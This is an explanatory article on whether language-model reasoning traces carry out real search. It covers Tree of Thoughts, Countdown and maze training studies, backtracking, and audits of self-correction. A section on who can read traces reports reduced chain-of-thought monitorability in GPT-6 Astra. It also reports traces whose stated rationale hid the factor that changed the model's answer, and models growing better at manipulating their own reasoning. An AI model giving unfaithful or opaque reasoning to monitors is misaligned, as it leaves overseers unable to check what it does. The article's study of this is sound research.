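# Whether chain-of-thought reasoning in language models explores alternatives before acting

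## What it means to explore alternatives before acting

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes intermediate text before it answers or acts. The text often reads like deliberation. For example, a model playing a board game may write down one move, object to it, consider a second and then play a third. Researchers disagree about whether such text is a search that determines the move or accompanies a choice made in some other way. The answer matters for safety as well as theory, because developers read this text to check what their systems are doing.

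### Tokens, chains of thought and reasoning models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The name for this is autoregressive generation, and Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, write it as a product. For a text x of n tokens,

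p(x) = p(x[1]) × p(x[2] | x[1]) × … × p(x[n] | x[1], …, x[n−1]).

The probability of each token depends only on the tokens before it. The model cannot take back a token, but it can write later ones, such as "no, that fails", that change what follows.

With a chain of thought, the model first samples a thought z1 given the question, then z2 given the question and z1, and so on, and finally samples the answer given the question and all the thoughts. In an arithmetic problem, a thought might be a single intermediate equation. The model samples thoughts the same way it samples any other text, but the answer can then depend on the intermediate results the model has written.

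At first, researchers got chains of thought by prompting, such as by putting a few worked examples before the question. A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn through this training to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* similarly describes Claude as trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning approaches that don't work. Both descriptions amount to a search. The obvious place to look for that search is the reasoning trace, which is the complete chain of thought from one run.

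### Search, and how to write one down

Search here means generating several options, evaluating them, and choosing one based on the evaluations. A full search also simulates what would follow from each option before evaluating it, and compares the evaluations before choosing. Yao and colleagues start from work from the 1950s by Newell, Shaw and Simon, who pictured problem solving as a tree in which each node is a partial solution and each branch is a step that changes it.

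Breadth and depth describe the size of such a tree. Breadth is the number of first options considered, and depth is the number of steps ahead the search follows them. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures both in a board game. If a player considers two first moves and imagines two replies to one of them but none to the other, the breadth is two and the greatest depth is two.

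A search can visit the tree in different orders. Breadth-first search extends all the leading options by one step before taking any of them further. Depth-first search follows one option until it succeeds or looks hopeless, then backtracks, which means returning to an earlier point and trying another option. Because depth-first search follows only one option at a time, a system that produces one token after another can write out the whole search.

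The Game of 24 shows how. The player gets four numbers and must combine them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once, to make 24. The space is small but too large to try casually: *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) puts it at nearly 13,000 expressions for any four numbers, although multiplying the 24 orders of the numbers by the 64 choices of operators and the 5 ways of bracketing gives 7,680. For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, a trace could run like this:

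1. 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. 13 + 13 − 10 = 16, and 13 × 13 is far too big. Nothing here makes 24, so back to the start.
3. 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
4. 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10.
5. Those give 18, 2 or 80, or a fraction. Back to 4, 4 and 10.
6. 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6.
7. 4 × 6 = 24, so the answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

The first dead end sends the work back to the original four numbers, and the second only as far as line 3. A conventional program would keep the unfinished branches in memory. Here the page does that job: the numbers left over at line 3 are still in the text when line 5 needs them, and the model conditions every new token on that text. So writing in sequence and searching are compatible. (Whether a trained model can reliably carry out such a procedure on harder problems is a separate matter.)

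However, a network could also produce the same seven lines by computing the solution while processing the puzzle, then writing two false starts because the solutions in its training data tend to contain them. Someone reading only the text cannot tell these cases apart.

### Four tests

Chen and colleagues point out that the dispute over whether language models plan has rested mainly on the models' performance, with little attention to the reasoning that led to it. They ask separately whether reasoning traces have the structure of a search and whether that search drives the decision. It helps to divide these questions further into four tests, each requiring stronger evidence than the last.

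1. The trace names alternatives. At least two options appear in the text.
2. The trace evaluates them. The text gives a verdict on the options and some ground for it, such as what would happen next.
3. The choice depends on the evaluations. Had they come out differently, the model would have acted differently.
4. The action was still open when the evaluation began. The model had not already settled on the answer that the text then led up to.

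Reading the trace is enough to apply the first two tests, and the Game of 24 trace passes both. The third requires an experiment, or at least a statistical model of how choices depend on the trace's contents. A researcher could, for example, change line 2 so that it wrongly reports success with 10, 13 and 13, and let the model continue. If the model then builds its answer on that branch, the verdict affected its choice. If it returns to 13 − 9 anyway, the result is ambiguous, since the model may have ignored the verdict or may have checked it and caught the error. A trace that passes the first two tests and fails the third may be post-hoc rationalization, meaning that the stated reasons did not produce the choice.

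The fourth test needs evidence about the model's state before the evaluation starts. One source is its activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing each token. Another is how much the outcomes vary when the model is restarted many times from the same point. A choice can be open even when its outcome is predictable. A chess program may return the same move every time from a given position, so anyone who has run it before can predict the move, but it still has to calculate for a minute to find it. Similarly, always solving 4, 9, 10, 13 correctly doesn't show that a model committed to its answer early. Evidence that the network had already worked out the answer before it wrote line 1 would count against the model on this test.

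The tests are not strictly nested. A model could begin with nothing settled, write evaluations, and then pick an option at random, which would pass the fourth test and fail the third. It could also lean heavily towards one answer from the start and still change course if the evaluations went badly enough. A model could also partly pass if its choice depended on only some of the evaluations in the trace. None of the four tests measures inhibition, the ability to hold back an impulsive response, which a model could in principle have without comparing alternatives.

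### Search run by an outside program

The third test is easy to pass in a setup like Tree of Thoughts, where Yao and colleagues had an ordinary computer program run the search and call a language model for parts of the work. Passing it this way does not settle what happens inside a trace. Yao and colleagues argued that chains of thought did not explore different continuations of a line of reasoning or use look-ahead or backtracking to help judge between them.

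For the Game of 24, the program gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the remaining numbers and prompted it to generate possible next equations. It then prompted GPT-4 to rate whether each resulting set of numbers could reach 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", sampling three ratings per set. The program kept the five best candidates and repeated the process until it had three equations. The test set contained 100 relatively hard puzzles.

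| Method, all with GPT-4 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Single chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most frequent answer among 100 chains | 9.0% |
| At least one correct among 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one candidate per step | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five candidates per step | 74% |

About 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first equation, and they could not go back and change it. The comparison is somewhat narrower than the figures of 74% and 4% suggest. The worked examples in the chain-of-thought prompt went straight to the solution in three equations, so the prompt contained no example of abandoning a bad start. The 4% is therefore the score for straight-line reasoning, not for traces like the seven-line one above. The program searched breadth-first and never returned to a candidate it had dropped, so the gain did not come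 from backtracking. When the program kept only one candidate at each step, its success rate was still 45%, so much of the benefit seems to have come from rating several proposals before committing to one.

Tree of Thoughts required a lot of computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) counts about 70 nodes per puzzle with four model calls at each, or about 280 calls. Researchers are still developing the approach. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) implements it as a graph of steps that grows while the program runs. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) instead has the model explore within its own output, without external tooling.

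When an outside program runs the search, the choice depends on the evaluations because someone programmed it to discard low-rated candidates. The 74% therefore shows that GPT-4 could supply useful proposals and ratings, but not that it would have compared them and acted on the comparison without the program. A reasoning model working through a single trace has no such program, so the four tests have to be applied to the model itself.

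### Who can read the traces

Applying them requires the reasoning trace, which outsiders do not have for most of the strongest models. Chen and colleagues ran a tournament among 27 models but could analyse the reasoning of only 14, because the proprietary ones returned summaries that left out intermediate steps. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their models as trying out alternatives, but according to their current documentation, neither provides a way to see the raw reasoning. OpenAI tells developers that its models use reasoning tokens to consider "multiple approaches to generating a response". Anthropic's customers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but the newer Claude models show no reasoning text by default.

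Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company has hidden the chain of thought since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. This was partly for safety, to protect the reasoning from supervision pressure. If nobody rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, training gives the model no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of it. He adds that a secondary reason was to make it harder for others to train models on the text.

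A summary of a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for the full text. It may omit the dead ends, which matter most in a study of search, and a researcher cannot edit it and have the original model continue from it. Nearly all the detailed evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which give access to the activations as well as the text. OpenAI has released some of these models, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on their raw reasoning, which its hosted models do not provide. Outside evaluators sometimes get temporary access to closed models. According to the Astra system card, the evaluation group Apollo Research had access for two days to a version of GPT-6 Astra with a visible chain of thought, but had no such access to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

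Even full access may reveal less than it used to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that the model's monitorability is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitorability is how well an observer, usually a second model, can work out from the available record what a model did. OpenAI attributes most of the drop in what the chain of thought reveals to shorter, less informative text, including more traces that are empty or nearly empty. Nobody asked the model to hide anything in these tests. When Astra writes at length, most of the difference between the two models disappears.

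Two sets of test tasks are exceptions, one on health queries and one on destructive actions. In both, OpenAI's researchers introduced a change that shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its trace looked independent of the change. This comes close to failing the third test, though the tasks were designed for monitoring rather than studying search.

OpenAI also found that, with written reasoning switched off, Astra can do far more than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. Pachocki cites this as one of three reasons the company's ability to rely on reading chains of thought is "progressively diminishing". The others are that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that reasoning is now mixed with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, many of which developers have to supervise.

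Fortune (2026) reported that safety researchers were also worried about Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models' reasoning steps became completely opaque. Raschka replies that reusing layers does not by itself suppress a visible chain of thought. A looped model may need fewer written tokens because more of the computation happens in activations, but he expects the same of a larger model. In either case, a short or empty trace would fail the first test, but it would not show that the model had considered only one option.

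## Whether a model that writes one token at a time can carry out a search

A model's design limits how much it can compare in its activations before it writes anything. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers, however hard the problem is. A transformer can do more work before answering only by writing more tokens, unless it reuses its layers, as looped models do.

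### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps change that limit. They let the number of steps grow with the input length n and asked which problems some transformer could solve at every input length.

| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of fixed-depth circuits, which excludes simulating every finite-state machine |
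| Proportional to log n | Slightly more at best, and still not directed graph connectivity |
| Proportional to n | Simulating any finite-state machine |
| Proportional to n² | Directed graph connectivity |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Directed graph connectivity is the basic search problem of deciding whether a set of one-way links between points contains a route from one given point to another. The exclusions in the table assume standard conjectures in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require.

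The positive results come from imitating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)),

which means that whatever a Turing machine can decide in t(n) steps, some transformer can decide with t(n) written tokens. To imitate the machine, the transformer has to recover what the machine stored earlier, so it needs a way to find the right place in the text. Merrill and Sabharwal build a lookup that turns each stored number into a vector. The inner product of two such vectors equals 1 only if the numbers match, so attention, the operation through which a network draws on earlier tokens, can pick out the matching position. They also prove an upper bound: a transformer that writes t(n) tokens can solve only problems for which memory of about t(n) + log n is enough. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related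 result by Li and colleagues, in which written steps let a network of fixed depth solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise require proportionally many layers.

These theorems describe what a transformer could do with ideal parameters. They don't show that training would find those parameters, and the positive results assume a slightly idealised network. They also concern inputs that grow without bound. A puzzle with four numbers has a fixed size, so a large enough network could in principle solve every instance without writing any intermediate steps.

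### The trace as working memory

A depth-first program keeps its unfinished branches in a stack, and often also keeps a list of the states it has visited. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, devised a text format that holds both. They used Countdown, a number game like the Game of 24 but with a target that varies. The format labels each state with its route from the start. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The start is node #0, and its first child, where 2 × 5 leaves 3 and 10, is #0,0. Whenever the search moves to a node, the text repeats the remaining numbers and the operations that produced them. Failed results stay in the text as a record of the states already visited.

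*State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens in general this way, as carrying a computation's state from one pass through the network to the next. It distinguishes this role from what the tokens mean to someone reading them as English. The two coincide in the Countdown training data, because a program wrote every line according to fixed rules, but they may differ in an ordinary reasoning trace.

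### Training on written searches

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and colleagues have argued that autoregressive models cannot plan or verify plans by themselves and need an external program to check what they propose. Gandhi and colleagues cite experiments by Kambhampati's group among the evidence that transformers struggle with planning, then discuss two explanations from other critics.

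One difficulty with writing one token at a time is that errors accumulate. Suppose each token has an independent chance e of introducing an error that ruins the solution. The chance of writing n tokens without such an error is then (1 − e)ⁿ, which is below 1% for e = 1% and n = 500. Another difficulty is looking ahead. The first step of a plan may be right only because of what it makes possible ten steps later, and a model trained only on finished solutions gets little practice at working that out.

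Both explanations assume that the text leads directly to the answer. If a model can recognise a dead end and go back, an error uses up some tokens but need not ruin the solution. If it can write out the consequences of a first step before settling on it, it doesn't have to foresee them all at once. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems also count against the strict claim that a model that writes one token at a time cannot search, though they are compatible with the weaker claim that ordinary training does not produce reliable planners.

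To test whether a model could be trained to search, Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 Countdown searches using 12 variants of breadth-first and depth-first search. Each problem had four input numbers and a target between 10 and 100. The search programs used rules of thumb, such as how far the sum of the remaining numbers was from the target. About 57% of the searches succeeded, and the researchers kept the failures in the training data. They then trained one 250-million-parameter transformer from scratch on these searches and another on direct solutions to all 500,000 problems.

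On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% of problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on clean solutions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the states it visited and those visited by each of the 12 programs it learned from ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, so it did not simply copy one of them. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the search models solved about 36% of a sample of problems on which the original searches had failed, and about 4% of a harder sample that none of the 12 programs could solve.

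There is fairly good evidence that these traces contribute to the model's solutions, because the scorer checked the trace itself for a correct path. The model could not write a failed search and then get credit for a correct answer found elsewhere. The traces record whether each finished result equals the target, but Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left out the scores that determined which branches the programs tried first. Readers can therefore see the order of the search but not the reasons for it.

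### Backtracking compared with fresh attempts

The gap between 51% and 26% also reflects how much each model wrote. The search-trained model could fill 4,096 tokens with attempts, while the other wrote a single solution of three equations. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, gave the two approaches the same computing budget. They trained small models from scratch, some on complete depth-first searches and others on only the correct path from each successful search. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one long trace. The direct model made many independent attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct.

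The direct model did better on Countdown at every budget, and the backtracking model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles. Qin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to depth. Countdown with four numbers takes only three steps. The first step has 24 options (6 pairs of numbers times 4 operations), the second has 12 and the third has 4, which makes 1,152 paths in all. Starting again therefore loses little work. It loses far more in the Sudoku puzzles, where only about 20 of the 81 cells were filled in.

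They tested this explanation by changing the depth of both games. They made Countdown deeper by stacking two puzzles, so that the player had to reach an intermediate number before the final target. The direct model's lead shrank and in some cases reversed. They made Sudoku shallower by filling in about ten more cells, which narrowed the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters but gave no clear trend at 17 million.

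The backtracking model also learned its teacher's bad habits. On Countdown, the number of dead ends it visited tracked the number that the depth-first program had visited on the same problem, while the direct model solved most problems within ten attempts. Increasing the backtracking model from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help, because it was already close to the limit set by its training searches. (Sudoku had more headroom, since the program that wrote its training traces solved nearly every puzzle.)

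Some of the written search was unnecessary. When Qin and colleagues removed one intermediate step from the Countdown training traces, the model solved 124 of 200 test problems instead of 102, although it missed 19 that the original had solved. This suggests that the model could work out one step ahead without writing it down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports search in a model that reasons in its hidden states instead of in written words.

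The direct model's success on Countdown depends on having a checker to identify correct answers. When Qin and colleagues instead took the most common answer among its attempts, accuracy fell to roughly that of a single attempt. This is a serious limitation when answers are hard to check, because a person asking for a plan or a diagnosis usually can't use a set of 64 answers knowing only that at least one is right.

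### Which models learn to search by reinforcement

Reasoning models usually learn to write long traces through reinforcement learning rather than by copying a search program. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why this works better for some models than others. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

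The researchers used another language model to look for four "cognitive behaviors" in the traces:

- Verification: checking an intermediate result.
- Backtracking: abandoning an approach that is failing.
- Subgoal setting: choosing an intermediate target.
- Backward chaining: working back from the goal, for example by looking for a number that divides the target.

Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama before reinforcement learning began, and its accuracy rose as verification and backtracking became more common. To test whether the behaviours caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama briefly on worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning. With examples that contained backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. With empty chains, or placeholder text as long as the worked examples, its accuracy stayed at about 30–35%, so extra tokens alone were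 not enough to produce the improvement.

Llama improved just as much when every worked example ended in a wrong solution as it did with correct ones, provided the examples showed the four behaviours. The reinforcement learning came after this priming and rewarded only correct answers. The examples could therefore teach Llama to check results and try again, while the rewards favoured the attempts in which doing so produced a correct answer. Gandhi and colleagues' finding is about what a model needs in order to start learning. It does not show that a trained model's answer is independent of what it writes.

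A second intervention used general mathematical text instead of Countdown examples. The researchers selected web pages that contained the four behaviours, rewrote them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this material. After reinforcement learning, this version matched Qwen. A version trained on the same amount of material without the behaviours improved little.

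When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Early on, Qwen checked its work with written remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. The later traces look less like evaluation because they contain fewer written verdicts, although the model still moved on from combinations that failed.

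### Traces that do not fit the problem

Kambhampati's group tested the content of traces more directly by training 0.5-billion-parameter models from scratch to find paths through mazes on 30-by-30 grids (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Semantics*). Each training example contained a maze, the A* algorithm's written search and the resulting path.

A* keeps a list of cells to explore and scores each cell n by

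f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It takes the cell with the lowest score, adds that cell's free neighbours to the list and repeats until it reaches the goal. In the written version, a "create" line records each cell that joins the list and a "close" line records each cell the algorithm has finished with. A program can check whether a model's trace follows these rules, which nobody can do reliably for pages of ordinary English.

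Models trained on correct traces did much better than models trained on paths alone, but they often produced a correct path after an invalid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each training maze with the trace from a different maze. Models trained this way performed about as well as those trained on correct traces, and did better on types of maze that were not in the training data.

Models trained on swapped traces write out a search of the wrong maze, so that search cannot determine the path they give. They must work out the path in their activations, from the maze description. A trace can therefore improve performance without describing the computation behind the answer, and a rise in accuracy after training on search traces is weak evidence that a model has learned to search.

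Some models may still use the content of their traces. Training a model only on irrelevant traces encourages it to do without them, whereas training on useful ones may lead it to rely on them. The evidence from models trained on correct traces is less clear, because validity here meant following A*, and a search can contain a mistake and still succeed. The *Stream of Search* model made about two arithmetic errors per trace and still solved half its problems. However, its answer had to appear within the search, while the maze models wrote their path separately afterwards, so they could more easily succeed despite a bad trace.

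The maze result also seems to conflict with the Countdown control, in which placeholder text did not help Llama. The experiments differ in at least two ways, either of which might explain the discrepancy. The maze models were trained on swapped traces throughout, while Llama was trained on placeholders only briefly before reinforcement learning. The swapped traces were also real A* searches with varied content rather than filler.

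Reinforcement learning made the maze answers more accurate without consistently making the traces more valid, and in some cases validity fell. The length of a trace also had little relation to how much computation the maze required. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, criticises research that treats length as a measure of thinking effort. It also criticises reading phrases such as "aha" as moments of insight. The maze experiments support the warning about length for small models trained on one task. Large reasoning models learn differently and from far more varied data, so they would need to be tested separately.

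### Whether reinforcement learning widens or narrows exploration

If reinforcement learning improves a model's search, it might do so by teaching the model new ways to solve problems or by making it more reliable at using the ones it already has. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When k is large, the average of pass@k over many problems is called coverage.

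Pass@1 and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is about 96%. If after training it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the other 40%, its pass@1 rises to 60% but its pass@64 falls to 60%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They concluded that this training only selects among reasoning paths already present in the base models, and that the trained models could no longer solve some problems that the base models could solve given enough attempts.

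Qin and colleagues' direct Countdown model fits that account closely. After reinforcement learning, it solved a little over 40% of the test problems at the first attempt, all of which it could previously solve within 64 attempts. Its attempts became less varied, so making more of them helped less. The backtracking model, by contrast, improved at every budget. It eventually solved nearly 70% of problems, compared with 57% for the depth-first program that had supplied its training traces, and its mistakes became less like the program's. The model had therefore learned to do more than imitate the program. This doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because the relevant comparison would be with many attempts by the same backtracking model before reinforcement learning.

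*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in reply that training can also extend coverage. Its method uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. The paper reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Since the new reasoning patterns come from the teacher, the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' claim about reinforcement learning on its own. Common training methods narrow coverage, but the narrowing is apparently avoidable.

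Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trace much of the loss to the training data, and mainly to "forks in the road", where several continuations look equally good and the training solution takes one without explanation. They built a test from chains of equations such as m = n + 12 and k = m + 3. Two chains start at the same variable, but only one leads to the target variable. A solution written forwards must choose a chain in its first step, which a solution written backwards from the target avoids.

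The researchers trained two small pretrained models to imitate these solutions. With backwards solutions, coverage quickly became almost perfect and stayed there. With forwards solutions, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k for larger k rose and then fell. The models became highly confident in whichever chain they chose, even when it was wrong, and just reordering the equations could change their choice. The same pattern appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of further imitation.

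Adding one sentence before the first step of the forwards solutions prevented the loss. The sentence listed the variables the target depended on and named the chain to follow. The smaller model then reached 93% on pass@1 and 100% on pass@32, and held both for the rest of training. The added sentence is a short piece of backward chaining, placed early enough to influence the choice of chain. Without it, a solution that names the right chain doesn't show the model how to find it.

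Coverage is an imperfect measure of exploration because it compares separate traces, while a search takes place within one. A depth-first program gives the same answer on every run, so its pass@64 equals its pass@1, even if it examines hundreds of branches each time. A reasoning model could lose variety across attempts while exploring more in each. Nguyen and colleagues draw this distinction when they compare their work with *Stream of Search*.

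They also found that the first word of a trace can affect whether a model backtracks at all. They tested small models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained on the output of its larger ones. Starting a trace with "Okay" tended to produce long reasoning with checks and second thoughts, while starting it with "To" tended to produce a short, direct solution. On mathematics benchmarks, changing only the first word changed accuracy by up to 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8. When asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, one model gave 116 by default, but with "Okay" at the start it converted the numbers, checked the sum and gave the correct answer, 146.

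The longer style did not always help. Asked for the capital of Greece, one model answered Athens when its trace began with "The". When the trace began with "Okay", the model recalled Athens but then went back and forth between Athens and Thessaloniki, giving reasons for each, and wrongly chose Thessaloniki. Some of those reasons relied on invented geography.

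## What reasoning traces contain when they are counted and audited

The best-known evidence that reasoning models search is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). The company had trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first showing it any worked reasoning. Partway through training, the model interrupted a solution to re-evaluate it and wrote "That's an aha moment I can flag here" (reproduced in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). DeepSeek presented this as an example of reinforcement learning producing unexpected and sophisticated behaviour.

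### Counting words such as "wait"

DeepSeek supported the anecdote with word counts. Three people drew up a list of reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Responses also grew longer during training, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes, so length could explain part of a rise in the raw count.

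Some of this language was present before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained to make R1-Zero, on 500 mathematics questions and found that some of its answers already contained "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero used such language more often, but this did not necessarily make its answers more accurate.

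*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs whose starting models hardly ever wrote the word, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. In 17 of those runs, "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. One model went from 10.8% to 91.4% while writing "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens, though its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. Other openers, such as "hmm" and "let me check", did not replace "wait".

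Models usually picked up the word "wait" from their training data. Of 14 models that did not use "wait" before developers fine-tuned them on reasoning traces, 13 used it afterward. Reinforcement learning could then increase the rate, which rose from about 5 to about 13 per thousand tokens in one version of OLMo-3, an open model.

Kou and colleagues also tested whether models write "wait" in response to errors. They gave models a partial solution in two versions, one correct and one with an arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" or a similar word followed within two sentences. Reinforcement learning made OLMo-3 more likely to write these words after an error, but also more likely to write them when the partial solution was correct. The frequency of "wait" is a poor measure of search, because some models solve hard problems without it and others write it when there is nothing to correct.

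### How often a later answer replaces the first

Counting answers is more informative, because a change of answer is visible regardless of the wording around it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on problems from five mathematics benchmarks of varying difficulty.

A second language model read each trace and marked every line that gave a candidate answer to the question asked. This did not require solving the problem. People who checked 426 of these extractions judged 94% correct. A program then marked each candidate right or wrong and compared it with the one before. Kang and colleagues use "reflection" for the text after the first candidate. They call a reflection confirmatory if it repeats a right answer or the same wrong one, and corrective if it replaces a wrong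 answer with a right one.

Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The correction rate is low partly because many first answers were already right. A better measure is how often a right candidate follows a wrong one. Kang and colleagues report this rate for small models they fine-tuned, and it was still only about 4–6%. It did not improve when they raised the share of fine-tuning example traces that contained a correction from 0% to 100%.

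Even so, reflection helped somewhat. Kang and colleagues built a detector that ended the reasoning as soon as a candidate answer appeared. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this saved 29.9% of the tokens but raised the average error rate from 15.3% to 19.1%, which suggests that the later text had been preventing about one error in five. On the easiest benchmark, the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. Some of the added errors may have occurred because the detector mistook an intermediate result for an answer and stopped the reasoning too early.

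Other studies also find few useful corrections. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 277,534 reasoning steps into 17 categories, such as proposing a hypothesis, changing branch and checking a result. A language model labelled most of the steps, using instructions they had tuned to match expert judgments. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five of its wrong first answers, and all five corrections concerned formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

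In a follow-up test, Chen, Wu and colleagues took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after that answer and prompted the model to explain what had gone wrong, consider what would have happened otherwise and adjust its strategy. The models then corrected 43 of the 62 answers. This suggests the models often could have found the error but did not look for it effectively. However, every case began with a wrong answer, so the result does not show how often the same prompting would make a model abandon a correct one.

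*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first complete solution in a trace with the solutions that followed. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, all five models tested went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the shares were 13.0% and 7.1%, excluding cases where both solutions were right. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, found a small net gain. The difference may come from what each study measured, since a model can write a faulty second solution and still give the answer from its first.

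Some hesitations in reasoning traces have little effect on the final answer. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, noticed that models tended to assign "wait" a lower probability when the passage that followed merely affirmed earlier work. Blocking the word whenever its probability was low shortened traces by 8.4% to 18.7% across five models, with almost no change in accuracy.

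### Alternatives tried before the first answer

The figures from *First Try Matters* leave out everything a model tries before its first candidate answer. The seven-line Game of 24 trace for 4, 9, 10 and 13 contains two abandoned branches but only one candidate answer, on the last line. By this measure it has no reflection, even though it is a written search. A finding that models rarely change their answers is therefore compatible with extensive exploration before the first one.

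There is some indirect evidence that models explore before reaching a first candidate answer. On harder benchmarks, the first candidate came later in the trace and fewer candidates followed it. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty, since models re-examine their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones. Another possible explanation is that models do most of their exploring on hard problems before they have an answer to re-examine.

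Their training experiments also suggest that the reasoning before the first answer matters more than later corrections. They fine-tuned two models on traces cut off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total training tokens the same. On average, the models trained on traces with six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for 0.3. The number of tokens before the first answer hardly changed, so the models had not learned to write a longer search. They may have learned to search better within the same length, or to make fewer mistakes.

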